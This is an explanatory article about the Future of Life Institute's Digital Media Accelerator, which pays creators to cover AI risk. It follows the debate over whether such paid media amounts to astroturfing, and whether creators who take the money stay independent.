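# Criticism of the Future of Life Institute's Digital Media Accelerator and the debate over paid media on AI risk

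## What the accelerator funds and how creators are paid to cover AI risk

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, opened the Digital Media Accelerator in 2025. The grant programme pays creators to explain those risks to their audiences on YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, podcasts and newsletters. Other groups concerned about AI risk also pay creators, on their own terms. Critics see a paid influence campaign presented as public concern, and doubt that creators who take the money stay independent. FLI and its supporters answer that creators disclose the funding, and that the AI industry spends far more on its own messages.

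### FLI and its money

Jaan Tallinn, Max Tegmark, Viktoriya Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark founded FLI in 2014, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site that many people in AI safety use. The institute makes grants, lobbies in the United States, the European Union and the United Nations, and runs public campaigns. In late 2025, according to Combs in *Protect what's human*, it got hundreds of scientists, politicians and celebrities to support a call to prohibit superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would reason better than people.

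The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says on its *Finances* page that it takes no money from Big Tech, governments, or any company trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI as capable as people across most tasks). It reports more than 1,800 donations over the years and names Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, as its largest donor by far.

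Despite that long list of donors, one donor supplied 99% of Future of Life Institute's revenue in 2025, according to its audited *Financial Statements*. Lightcone Foundation, a related nonprofit whose board includes FLI's executive director, granted $45.2 million, while all other donors together gave about $37,000. According to FLI's finances page, it did little fundraising that year and relied on "funds functioning as an endowment". The Lightcone grant is therefore probably older gift money, much of it Buterin's, moving between sister organisations, though the accounts don't trace it that far. If this reading is right, no AI company has paid to shape FLI's message, but FLI's budget is also a poor measure of how many people support it today.

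Vitalik Buterin, who gave FLI Shiba Inu tokens in 2021, now says he is no longer closely aligned with the group. He expected FLI to raise $10–25 million from the tokens at most, but it raised around $500 million, according to BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*. He objects that FLI moved from a wide agenda on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of human prospects) to cultural and political advocacy about AI. He would prefer open-source defensive technology, as Ergin reports in *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Concerns Over FLI’s Shift In Strategy*. FLI says he has no role in its decisions.

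Tallinn, by contrast, still sits on the board and has donated in the past. He was an early investor in Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, according to Nitasha Tiku's April 2026 Washington Post report, which ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. His investment matters because industry groups accuse safety campaigners of wanting rules that would favour Anthropic. FLI lists Anthropic among the companies whose money it refuses.

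FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025. It spent $17.4 million the year before, according to the tax filings on ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* page. Of the 2025 total, $26.7 million went to grants to other charities and $5.8 million went to media and outreach. The accounts do not list the accelerator separately.

### What the accelerator offers

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) begins its *Digital Media Accelerator* page with its position on AI, before giving any terms. It argues that AI companies are "recklessly racing unchecked" towards AGI without a way to control it, and that the better course is "Tool AI", systems built to empower humans rather than replace them. FLI is open about wanting creators who will spread awareness of these risks, and it is not offering money for journalism about AI in general.

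The page mostly states FLI's preferences rather than conditions for funding. FLI favours creators who already have a following and people with a strong idea for reaching audiences new to the subject. It is "especially eager" to fund those who will make AI safety a regular part of their output. *Digital Media Accelerator*, a listing on an effective altruism jobs and funding board, gives the location as remote and global.

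FLI's examples of fundable work include a series of YouTube explainers, a TikTok account for daily AI news, a newsletter on new safety research, and a podcast about progress towards AGI for general listeners. Two more examples involve existing channels on other subjects. An education account might make a short series on what advanced AI will do to jobs, or a gadget channel might start covering AI risk. Most of the argument about paid media concerns these last two examples, since the audience came for something else.

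Every successful applicant must disclose FLI's support "in a manner appropriate for their platform". The page sets no wording or placement for the disclosure, so these are largely up to the creator and the law. It also has no information on whether FLI reads scripts or watches a cut before publication.

Since September 2026, FLI has prioritized three subjects: the industry's "race-to-replace" and how to turn towards "a more pro-human path"; emerging risks, harms and incidents from advanced systems; and how people might lose control of such systems and what would follow. In older text still on the page, FLI asks for explanations of AGI, control problems, misaligned goals and the concentration of power in Big Tech. The first new priority goes beyond explanation because it includes a policy direction as well as a topic. FLI also warns that reviews are taking longer than normal.

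Ben Cumming, FLI's head of communications, told Tiku that the accelerator had funded 30 projects since its launch, and the application form gave a planned budget of $100,000 a month, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. That budget comes to $1.2 million a year, under 3% of what FLI spent in 2025, but FLI has not published how much the accelerator actually paid out.

The programme's page also doesn't list grantees or grant sizes, so grantees are known only if they disclose the funding themselves. Petr Lebedev, a physics PhD who used to work for the science channel Veritasium, disclosed his while seeking donations for his own channel, SciencePetr, on Manifund, a site where projects raise charitable money. He reported receiving $35,000 from FLI through the "Digital Media Incubator", evidently the accelerator, when the channel had about 40,000 subscribers. If his grant were typical, 30 of them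 would cost a little over $1 million, which is consistent with the planned budget, but one grant is weak evidence of the average size.

### Four ways of paying

A grant of this kind pays for a creator's own project. Donors were making such grants well before FLI opened its programme. For example, the animation channel Rational Animations had received about $4.4 million, according to figures it gave Abramovitch (*How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*). The funder chooses the person and the proposal, and the creator then works for months, in principle without the funder's direction.

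A sponsor pays for one video, or a segment of one, on a creator's existing channel. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, funds media this way. It uses its site *Superintelligent AI* to ask visitors to help prohibit the development of superintelligence, and the videos it has made with creators have titles like "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". It also sponsored an episode of the educational channel SciShow. According to Lebedev's accounts, BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, paid him $120,000 for three videos promoting those courses, so he received more for each video than from his whole FLI grant. A proposal on Manifund would pay small creators much less, $100 to $400 per video, depending on its views after seven days.

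The Frame Fellowship pays for a creator's time and training. *The Frame Fellowship* listing for the first round, in early 2026, offered eight weeks in San Francisco with flights, housing, meals, a stipend and production costs, plus mentoring from established AI safety communicators. In return, fellows had to devote a fixed share of their output to AI's effects on society. The organisers chose 11 fellows from over 150 applicants and counted more than 260 pieces of content with an estimated 7 million views, an average of about 27,000 each. They also report that 60% of the fellows later received funding or contracts from FLI, ControlAI, BlueDot and others, so some creators have been paid in more than one of the four ways.

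The second round was larger and had closer ties to the advocacy groups. *Meet the Fellows* announced 14 people for ten weeks from 7 September to 15 November 2026, including a former CNBC correspondent and an investigative reporter with credits at The New York Times. Several were to work with particular organisations, some in roles that are hard to distinguish from communications jobs. One was to turn research at the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, into popular content, and another was to build a "growth and content engine" for MATS, a research training programme.

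FLI also buys advertising, which involves no independent creators. It launched its Protect What's Human campaign on 9 February 2026 and said it could spend up to $8 million. The campaign was to start in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, with an initial six or seven figures in each state. The announcement, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026), presents the campaign as a response to the industry's election spending. The advertisements hardly mention extinction. Combs describes one 60-second spot about children growing up without human friends and teachers, and another about the hands that built America, which ends with the words "Protect what's human, regulate AI."

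At its maximum budget, that one campaign would cost as much as 80 months of the accelerator at the planned rate. The advertisements are therefore more relevant than the accelerator to concerns that FLI influences opinion through its spending. The accelerator raises a different concern, about trust, because viewers hear the message from somebody they already follow. A complaint about one of these arrangements may not apply to the others. For example, Frame has a content quota, but FLI has published no such requirement for its grantees.

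### Why the groups turned to creators

For about a decade, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars to persuade elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the money created a supply of people to work at AI companies, universities, think tanks and the US government, but it did much less to reach the general public.

According to ControlAI's figures, the 2025 and 2026 videos on its own YouTube channel had drawn just over 8,000 views in total by the time of the April report, while a single paid collaboration in 2025 drew 1.6 million, about 200 times as many. The comparison somewhat overstates the creator's advantage, since an established channel's audience would have watched something that week anyway. Views also don't measure whether anyone changed their mind, and the price ControlAI paid for the collaboration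 isn't public. Still, no plausible correction closes a gap of that size, and a group that wants to be heard soon has an obvious reason to pay creators who already have an audience.

A creator who commented on Abramovitch's analysis put the views on FLI's own channel at 17 million, about 12 million of them from three films on autonomous weapons and nuclear war. FLI's podcast accounted for only about one million. An advocacy group can therefore reach a mass audience on its own, at least with an expensive film, but regularly publishing its own material does not seem to be enough.

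Abramovitch, who helps direct grants through Manifund, had by September 2025 tried to put a price on attention. His unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute:

views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Qa measures how influential the audience is. Qf measures how important the message is and how well the video conveys it. Qm, which ranges from −1 to 1, measures how closely the message matches what the donor wants to say. Good AI safety channels scored 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. He compared this with a 30-second Super Bowl advertisement, which costs $8 million and reaches 120 million viewers. That gives about 8 unadjusted minutes per dollar, or 24 after he triples the value of the mostly American audience.

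Part of that advantage comes from the weights, which are his own judgements. He scored the audience of Robert Miles, one of the earliest AI safety YouTubers, at 12. But Mox's plan for a paid creator fellowship used a figure of about 120 viewer minutes per dollar, which is still about fifteen times the Super Bowl's 8. The inputs are also uncertain. The same commenter said that the analysis gave his short videos 18 adjusted minutes per dollar when he calculated 389, and that it assumed viewers watch a third of a podcast when his own most-viewed ones averaged 12%. He added that some of the podcasts had bought views with advertising.

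Because of Qm, a donor who follows this formula pays for agreement as well as attention, and a video that argues the opposite case counts as a loss. That is a reasonable way to spend a campaign budget, but it also gives critics who worry about independence a concrete example. The formula is one grantmaker's method, though, and FLI has not said how it scores applications.

### Chronology, 2025 to late 2026

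- 2025: FLI opens the accelerator. ControlAI pays for the collaboration that reaches 1.6 million views.
- September 2025: Abramovitch publishes his estimates of viewer minutes per dollar.
- Undated, after the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025: an essay on fromjason.xyz attacks two videos by Hank Green, the YouTube star behind SciShow. It calls such warnings a strategy of regulatory capture, meaning that they would produce rules which kill open-source AI and leave the technology to a few billionaires.
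- January to March 2026: Frame runs its first fellowship.
- 9 February 2026: FLI launches Protect What's Human.
- 18 April 2026: Tiku's report brings the industry's objections together. Super PACs (US political committees that may spend without limit on elections) with backing from Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump accuse "doomers" of impeding American progress. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's sour view of AI. From another side, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI & Digital Policy objects that money on both sides has polarised the field and drawn attention from civil rights.
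- September 2026: FLI names its new priority topics, and Frame's second round begins.
- Early October 2026: the Center for AI Safety (2026) announces three initiatives to mobilise creators and the music industry, among others.
- 9 October 2026: Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues in Fortune that warnings of extinction also advertise how powerful the technology is.

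## The charge of astroturfing and the case for funding AI-risk media

Astroturfing means making a sponsored campaign look like spontaneous public support by hiding who pays for or organises it. Critics of AI-risk funding often use the word more loosely, for any large sum behind a message they distrust. Among them, allies of the AI industry believe that rich donors have turned Americans against a useful technology, while many of the industry's critics believe that warnings of extinction help AI companies.

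### Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, argued on X that a network of billionaires had manufactured public distrust of AI by paying for a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. According to Roytburg's *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025), he was attacking donors from effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to use evidence to do the most good with their money. The best known are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

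Sacks cited as evidence a poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought that AI's benefits outweigh its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. He attributed the difference to "propaganda money". But the two countries differ in many other ways, including China's state-controlled press, so comparing them at one moment can't isolate the effect of donations.

The $1 billion figure he complained of comes from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who has spent years mapping the groups that warn about AI. It covers money for studying or reducing existential risk, so it includes technical research as well as publicity. Moskovitz's organisation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is by far the largest donor on her list, and it funds safety research at companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. The Bull Moose Project, an America First group, put the total at $5.9 billion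 over six years, but the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) describes that total as also including left-of-centre political causes and lobbying.

Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a prominent newsletter on effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job loss, which the billionaires don't talk about. He also thinks the donors' wealth is no argument against the risk. The same reasoning applies to Sacks. According to the watchdog group Revolving Door Project, he had hundreds of conflicting investments in crypto and AI companies while he worked for the White House, which is a reason to check his claim but not to dismiss it.

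People often mention the super PAC Leading the Future alongside Sacks, and Fortune (2025) reported when the PAC launched that its position would mostly match his. But the PAC's stated complaint was about policy. It promised to oppose politicians whose agenda would "stifle innovation" or help China take the lead in AI, and it does not seem to have argued that donors invented the public's distrust.

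### Weiss-Blatt's trail of grants

Weiss-Blatt's own work is more specific, naming individual grants and concluding that the hundreds of groups on her map are a top-down movement rather than a grassroots one. In *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026), a review of a documentary about AI, she objects that the film places Tristan Harris midway between the doomers and the enthusiasts. His organisation, the Center for Humane Technology, had taken $500,000 from FLI.

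Future of Life Institute's *Center for Humane Technology* (2023) confirms the grant and gives its purpose as policy work and "messaging cohesion within the AI xrisk community", meaning help for groups that worry about extinction to send a more consistent message. FLI therefore paid to encourage some of the agreement among these groups. It disclosed this on its own website. The grant came about two years before the accelerator began and went to an advocacy group rather than a creator.

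FLI has also paid for media outside the accelerator. It gave the AI Narrative Project $250,000 to interest storytellers in AI safety, and it lists a 2025 grant to the production company HITRECORD for digital content about AI safety, ethics and risks. It also gave $487,000 to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism and stated that it has no editorial control over the reporting.

A grant to the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, gives critics a stronger example than the one Weiss-Blatt found. FLI awarded it in 2025 for a project called "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI". In March 2026 the think tank endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a list of 33 principles written by a broad coalition that FLI had convened. FLI's press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), quotes a senior fellow of the think tank supporting the declaration but doesn't mention the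 grant. FLI's page on the Institute for Family Studies, dated four months later (17 July 2026), lists the amount as $550,000. The Center for Humane Technology and a Utah faith initiative called Organized Intelligence also received FLI money and endorsed the declaration.

FLI did not necessarily buy their opinions, since funders tend to pick people who already agree with them. The American Federation of Teachers, a large union with its own members and income, also signed, and its president said the two organisations had been "on parallel tracks for quite a while". But readers could not tell from the press release which supporters FLI had paid.

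### Extinction as the industry's ghost story

Other critics object that the message helps AI companies. Paris Marx, who hosts the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*, argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) that stories of rogue AI win press coverage and impress investors, while the companies themselves are the greater threat. In *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025), published on fromjason.xyz, the blogger Jason compares such stories to the ghost tours of Savannah, Georgia, which entertain visitors who might otherwise think about the city's slave trade. His essay is about ControlAI and a video it paid for, not about FLI.

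Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies to the tobacco industry, whose executives met at New York's Plaza Hotel in December 1953 and decided to call for more research instead of fighting the science directly. AI companies, he argues, flood the debate with possible future risks. A position paper from his employer, the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, argues that imagined catastrophes with enormous hypothetical numbers draw attention away from immediate harms that are harder to count. Bender and Hanna's podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026) mocks Senator Bernie Sanders for hosting a panel on existential risk with FLI's co-founder Max Tegmark.

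Marx and Sacks can't both be right about the industry as a whole, because one thinks the warnings enrich it and the other thinks they are turning its customers away. Whether the warnings help AI companies depends largely on what the people giving them ask for. A licensing system could protect large companies from open-source competitors, which is Jason's complaint about ControlAI. But the largest companies seem to have little reason to fund calls for a ban on superintelligence, which FLI and ControlAI both support, because it would stop them from building what they are racing to develop.

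Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised its safety practices, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that helping the labs is not why advocates raise the alarm. He partly agreed with the critics, however, saying that many in AI safety may be "too cozy with AI companies" and reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much. His denial concerns only motives, so the warnings could still help the companies.

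The complaint about present harms applies less to FLI than it did a few years ago. The declaration calls for labels on bots, protection of children from manipulative chatbots, and criminal liability for executives in some egregious cases. Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal, endorsed it. Her remark about a "ghost story" hijacking attention opens Jason's essay. The Center for AI and Digital Policy also endorsed the declaration, although its president, Merve Hickok, objects to the money on both sides.

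### Humans First

In March 2026 the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel accused a new campaign group, Humans First, of being a false grassroots movement. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* called it a "censorship vehicle" that effective altruists had built to win over the right. Sacks shared the essay in a post that received over 21 million views, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. About 75 people came to the meeting NBC attended that week.

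Much of what Schachtel wrote about the group's origins is accurate. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* confirms that two people from the Center for AI Safety incorporated the group in California in January 2026. The center also lent it money. Amy Kremer, the Trump ally who now chairs Humans First, told Transformer that the group had not repaid the loan. She would not say how large it was. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, has also given the center more than $10 million, so Transformer had no obvious reason to exaggerate these facts.

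No reporting so far connects FLI to Humans First beyond its work with Joe Allen on the declaration. The Dossier, citing The Verge, says that Allen, a former correspondent for Steve Bannon's *War Room*, became a co-founder of the group "in collaboration with" FLI. But *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026), The Verge's report, says only that Tegmark invited Allen to a meeting in Manhattan and then to the New Orleans conference behind the declaration. It does not mention FLI founding or funding Humans First, and a correction gives Allen's title as senior fellow. Allen says he discussed creating the group with the Center for AI Safety's leaders in the summer of 2025.

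The censorship charge is also weak, since the group's main campaign in March asked politicians to refuse money from AI companies. The evidence of astroturfing is mixed. Professionals designed the movement, and according to Schachtel its website left out the founders, but one of its organisers told NBC about the center's role and the loan. Transformer's reporter went to a protest against a data centre in New Jersey, where residents had been organising on their own. Those who spoke to the reporter knew little about Humans First beyond its name.

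According to Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?*, Schachtel himself advises Innovation Council Action, a group that announced a $100 million campaign for Trump's AI agenda with Sacks's endorsement. His newsletter, The Dossier, makes a similar charge against the Tarbell Center, which funds journalism about AI. Its *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* puts the center's average funding at more than $7,600 an article.

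### Does the rhetoric encourage violence?

The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers" after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. A Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book arguing that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. This is some evidence of what the suspect was reading, but much weaker evidence of his motive.

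Weiss-Blatt had made a similar argument in December 2025, after OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over threats from a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI, who believed the company would "kill everyone and every living thing on earth". It isn't absurd to worry about what a few people will do if they take such a sentence literally. But Weiss-Blatt also notes that Stop AI ran on volunteers and, unlike most of the groups she studies, had no rich donors. Her example is therefore about the effect of the message, and doesn't support the idea that paid media pushed anyone towards violence.

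Creators have a commercial reason to make the message more frightening. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel on AI safety, told Frame fellows about a video that flopped until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder". It then reached 10 million views.

### What supporters say the money is for

Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, says there is a "massive awareness gap with the public" and that many people now get their information from creators. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who founded the research group Palisade, decided that the field had plenty of studies of how AI can evade human control but lacked people who could explain them. At the same Frame event, he recalled testing explanations on strangers in bars and Ubers, because terms like "mesa-optimizers" meant nothing to them.

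Some creators also reach people the institutes never would. Janet Oganah, a Kenyan-born Frame fellow who posts on TikTok about AI and work, has an audience that is about 70% women, many of them in East Africa and the African diaspora. This reach seems a stronger argument for paying creators than the awareness gap, because it doesn't depend on the public being ignorant.

FLI's Ben Cumming points to the breadth of the coalition, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer that there is no other issue on which Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders are "fighting for the same thing". FLI's press release names Bannon, Nader and Beck among the declaration's endorsers but not Sanders, though it leaves more than 100 others unnamed. People with such different politics are unlikely to be following one donor's orders. They also don't necessarily share FLI's greatest fear. Allen, for instance,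 has never believed that AI will bring collective ruin.

Neither FLI, Tegmark, nor FLI's president, Anthony Aguirre, appears to have answered the astroturfing charge directly. The closest thing to an answer is Aguirre's description, in the March press release, of "a powerful and growing movement of ordinary Americans". Allen told The Verge that nobody can engineer such a movement with money or media. FLI had just launched its Protect What's Human advertisements, so it presumably thinks money can help such a movement.

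### Does the accelerator fit the definition?

On paper, the Digital Media Accelerator is not astroturfing, which requires concealing the sponsor, because FLI advertises the programme under its own name and requires grantees to disclose its support. A better term is issue advocacy, meaning paid speech about a public question that promotes neither a product nor a candidate. People may dislike issue advocacy by rich organisations, but that is a separate objection.

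The answer would change if FLI knowingly let grantees hide the money, accepted disclosures that few viewers would notice, or presented videos it had funded as proof that the public was rising up on its own. The press release with the Institute for Family Studies comes closest to the last case, although it involved an institution rather than a creator and FLI eventually published the grant. FLI publishes no list of the accelerator's grantees, so outsiders can't easily check whether they all disclose the funding.

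Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* gives a clearer example. It found posts that were probably paid for and mostly unlabelled, some attacking "AI doomers" and some promoting Schachtel's articles. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticises safety-minded political groups for also hiding funding, by routing money through nonprofits that need not name their donors.

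### Is public worry manufactured?

Americans are worried about AI. In October, AP-NORC (2026) reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% of US adults thought so, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought development was too slow. In November, Our World in Data (2026) compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five.

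These polls are better evidence than FLI's own. In a February poll for FLI's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), 1,004 likely voters chose between pairs of opposing statements about AI. FLI reports that 83% agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI. Few people would choose the opposing statement, so the result is weak evidence of how much voters care about the issue.

The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. If donors had manufactured the worry, one would expect people to worry most about existential risk, which the donors emphasise. The result is more believable because it is awkward for a group with this mission, though people who sell communication also benefit from evidence that more is needed. Weiss-Blatt's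 newsletter ran the headline "The Public Isn't Concerned or Mobilized by AI Doomsday Warnings", according to Reletter's *AI PANIC* listing. If she is right, Sacks can't use her research to explain why Americans dislike AI.

People can put their jobs first and still be concerned about extinction, however. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll that Our World in Data included, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. This also complicates Miotti's argument, because there is no obvious awareness gap when so many people already have this concern. The campaigns may have closed the gap, or it may never have been as wide as he thought.

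Polls alone can't settle which, because they measure how many people hold an opinion at a given time, and many things besides donor money changed over the same period. People used chatbots, read about layoffs, fought data centres in their towns and heard AI executives give their own warnings. Even a poll showing that viewers of AI-risk videos worry more than other people would not be enough, because worried people are more likely to watch such videos.

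Researchers could get better evidence by showing a funded video to a random half of a group and something unrelated to the other half, then asking both about AI several weeks later. FLI's advertising also allows a rough natural test because it began in only five states. If opinion shifted more in those states after February 2026 than in similar states without the advertisements, Sacks would have some evidence that paid media changes opinions. That would not explain why so many people were uneasy before the campaign.

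## Whether paid creators stay independent

Funding can influence what creators publish even when they disclose every payment. A funder might dictate the message, or it might choose creators who already share its views and give them no instructions. Creators might also slant a video in the hope of another grant. Only dictation is likely to leave written records, so the evidence on the other two is mostly indirect.

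### Scripts and instructions

On 5 September 2026 Sabine Hossenfelder, a German theoretical physicist with a popular YouTube channel, published a video called "I Was Offered Money to Tell You AI Will Kill Us". According to Huxiu's Chinese article *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (roughly "Who is making us anxious about AI?", 2026), the offer came from a lobbying firm that would not say whose money it was. The firm had already written a script and decided which papers she should cite, which warnings she should repeat and how frightened she should look. It left her little room to change any of this. She turned the offer down.

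If Huxiu has the details right, this was a plain attempt to dictate what a creator says. But second-hand accounts of the video differ on who approached her and how fixed the script was, and Huxiu doesn't name the firm. Its article is also inconsistent about FLI's $8 million, which the summary describes as spending to recruit ordinary people and the body describes as a budget for television, streaming and social media advertisements. Huxiu doesn't connect the offer to FLI, ControlAI or the Center for AI Safety, and neither of the latter two seems to have replied to the video.

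One refusal also doesn't show how often creators accept. A creator who took the money and read the script would have strong reasons not to make a video about it.

Huxiu gives more detail about FLI's Protect What's Human campaign, which apparently pays creators as well as buying advertisements. People First, the public relations firm that recruits them, is looking for construction workers, teachers, parents, musicians and veterans. Its recruitment page repeatedly mentions hard work, family, faith and freedom. Creators don't need a minimum number of followers. They write to a common framework, revise, publish, and are paid 10 to 15 working days later.

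That is much closer to ordinary advertising work than to a grant for a creator's own project. Huxiu doesn't make clear who asks for the revisions. If People First does, an FLI contractor influences these posts before the public sees them, and it would be misleading to present them as the independent views of teachers and veterans.

No similar account has emerged about the accelerator, but this is only mildly reassuring because reporters have no public list of grantees to question. The use of scripts is better established on the industry's side. Huxiu, citing WIRED, reports that Build American AI supplies them, and two parenting influencers used very similar lines about building AI in America, according to the WIRED article reproduced by the Tech Oversight Project (2026).

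### Choosing whom to fund

The Dossier argues that the Tarbell Center has no need to edit anyone's work if it can choose who gets the money. The center gives grants of up to $20,000 a story for AI journalism, and its fellows work in newsrooms for up to two years.

According to The Dossier, Tarbell says that donors have no involvement and that an independent panel scores the applications. Tarbell also says its staff never see or shape a story before publication, and that every funded article discloses the grant. The Dossier responds that Tarbell's staff make the final decision when the judges disagree, and that the published criteria nudge applicants towards subjects such as companies' safety pledges and "dangerous capabilities".

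The Dossier is right that this is a kind of editorial power. A rule against reading drafts protects a story from interference, but it doesn't affect which stories reporters propose. But the argument supports less than The Dossier claims. The article names no reporter who changed a conclusion to please Tarbell, and no good pitch that Tarbell rejected for being too optimistic about AI. A funded reporter at Bloomberg or The Guardian also has an editor who doesn't work for Tarbell.

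The argument applies more strongly to the accelerator because most YouTubers have no such editor. A creator who thinks AI will mostly take over dull work and leave people better off could hardly propose a series on the industry's "race-to-replace", one of FLI's priority topics, without disputing the premise. She probably wouldn't apply, so FLI would not have to reject her.

Even if every creator FLI funds is sincere, the public would still hear more from one side than it would without the funding. Viewers also lose evidence, because ten channels reaching the same conclusion separately is a reason to take it seriously, but much less of one if a single funder picked all ten for their interest in it.

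These groups select for more than agreement. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that they tend to approach science educators and people who already post about AI. Frame's first fellows included former climate activists and a creator who had recently come from BookTok, the part of TikTok devoted to books. Most of the fellows were new to the vocabulary of AI safety, so Frame can't have picked them mainly for their existing views on human extinction from AI. But they then learned the subject in a programme whose mentors were AI safety communicators, which could shape a newcomer's opinions more than a script would.

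### The hope of more money

Frame required fellows to devote 60% of their output during the eight weeks to AI's effects on society, which could mean workplace automation as well as catastrophe. The quota restricted their choice of subject, a real constraint on someone who normally reviews novels, but it did not dictate their opinions. As The Inquirer describes the rule, a fellow could apparently have met it with videos arguing that people worry too much about AI.

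Of the 11 first-round fellows, 60% (six or seven people) later got money from FLI and other groups. Anyone joining a later round can see that more money may follow, and can guess that a video mocking the idea of human extinction from AI would not help their chances.

That gives fellows a motive, but it doesn't show that any of them acted on it. Frame chose them from many applicants, and the qualities that impressed Frame would probably have impressed other funders anyway. A fairer test would compare the fellows' videos before, during and after the programme with those of applicants who narrowly missed a place, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

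Creators who want another grant must usually guess what donors value. The quality-adjusted viewer minute in Abramovitch and Chen's *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (2025) removes some of the guesswork, because its weights for audience (Qa), fidelity (Qf) and alignment (Qm) are public. Take an invented video that costs $10,000 and gets 1 million views. It lasts 10 minutes, and the average viewer watches 33% of it. The audience weight is 1, fidelity is 0.5 and alignment is 1:

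1,000,000 × 10 × 0.33 = 3,300,000 viewer minutes

3,300,000 × 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 1,650,000 adjusted minutes

1,650,000 ÷ 10,000 = 165 adjusted minutes per dollar

If the donor sets alignment at 0.5, the score falls to 82.5, even though the audience, viewing time and cost are unchanged. The creator could get back to 165 by doubling the views or halving the budget, but moving closer to the donor's opinion would probably be easier.

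Abramovitch gives the example of a donor whose favourite message is "change your career to an AI safety career" and who likes "pause AI" half as much. This donor would give a video calling for a pause a score of 0.5, even if its creator had no doubts about the danger.

Creators noticed their scores. Michaël Trazzi, who makes the AI safety podcast The Inside View and posts clips on TikTok, objected to a combined quality weight of 0.2 for his YouTube channel and calculated 2.7 himself. Abramovitch replied that creators in general wanted him to do the analysis in a way that would give them better numbers. However, nothing in the exchange shows anyone changing a video to raise a score.

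### What a viewer minute misses

The scores were in any case too unreliable to be worth trying to raise. The analysis credited Robert Miles with 31.6 million viewer minutes at a cost of $1 million. Miles replied that his own channel had over 46 million. He estimated another 97 million for his appearances on the channel Computerphile, and put his total grants at only about $300,000. By his calculation, the analysis had understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12.5 to 14.8. Some of this gap comes from a disagreement about method, since Abramovitch and Chen meant to count the value of unpaid time as a cost.

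Another commenter ranked the channels by views per dollar instead of minutes per dollar, and Trazzi's TikTok account came first with 217, about six times the runner-up's 36. Abramovitch, who counted minutes, had concluded that YouTube videos of 5 to 30 minutes did better than short clips. Donors would therefore push creators towards longer videos if they used his measure and towards short clips if they counted views.

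More fundamentally, the formula measures exposure rather than persuasion. A viewer who finishes a video and dismisses it adds as many minutes as one who changes career because of it. Several commenters raised this problem, and a few offered alternatives. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which informs the public about such risks, said the group surveys people to measure how many change their minds about whether AI is an existential risk. He reported an average lasting conversion rate of 22%. This measure is closer to what donors want to know, though the group was assessing its own work.

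Trazzi preferred to measure what viewers do. He cited Siliconversations, a YouTube channel that urged its audience to email their political representatives and generated about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views, a rate of 2.5%. He thought it worked because the whole video was about sending the email. Another commenter described the channel as FLI-funded. If so, FLI has supported at least one creator who asks viewers for political action as well as explaining the risk, but it is unclear from the comments whether FLI paid for that video or had any say in it.

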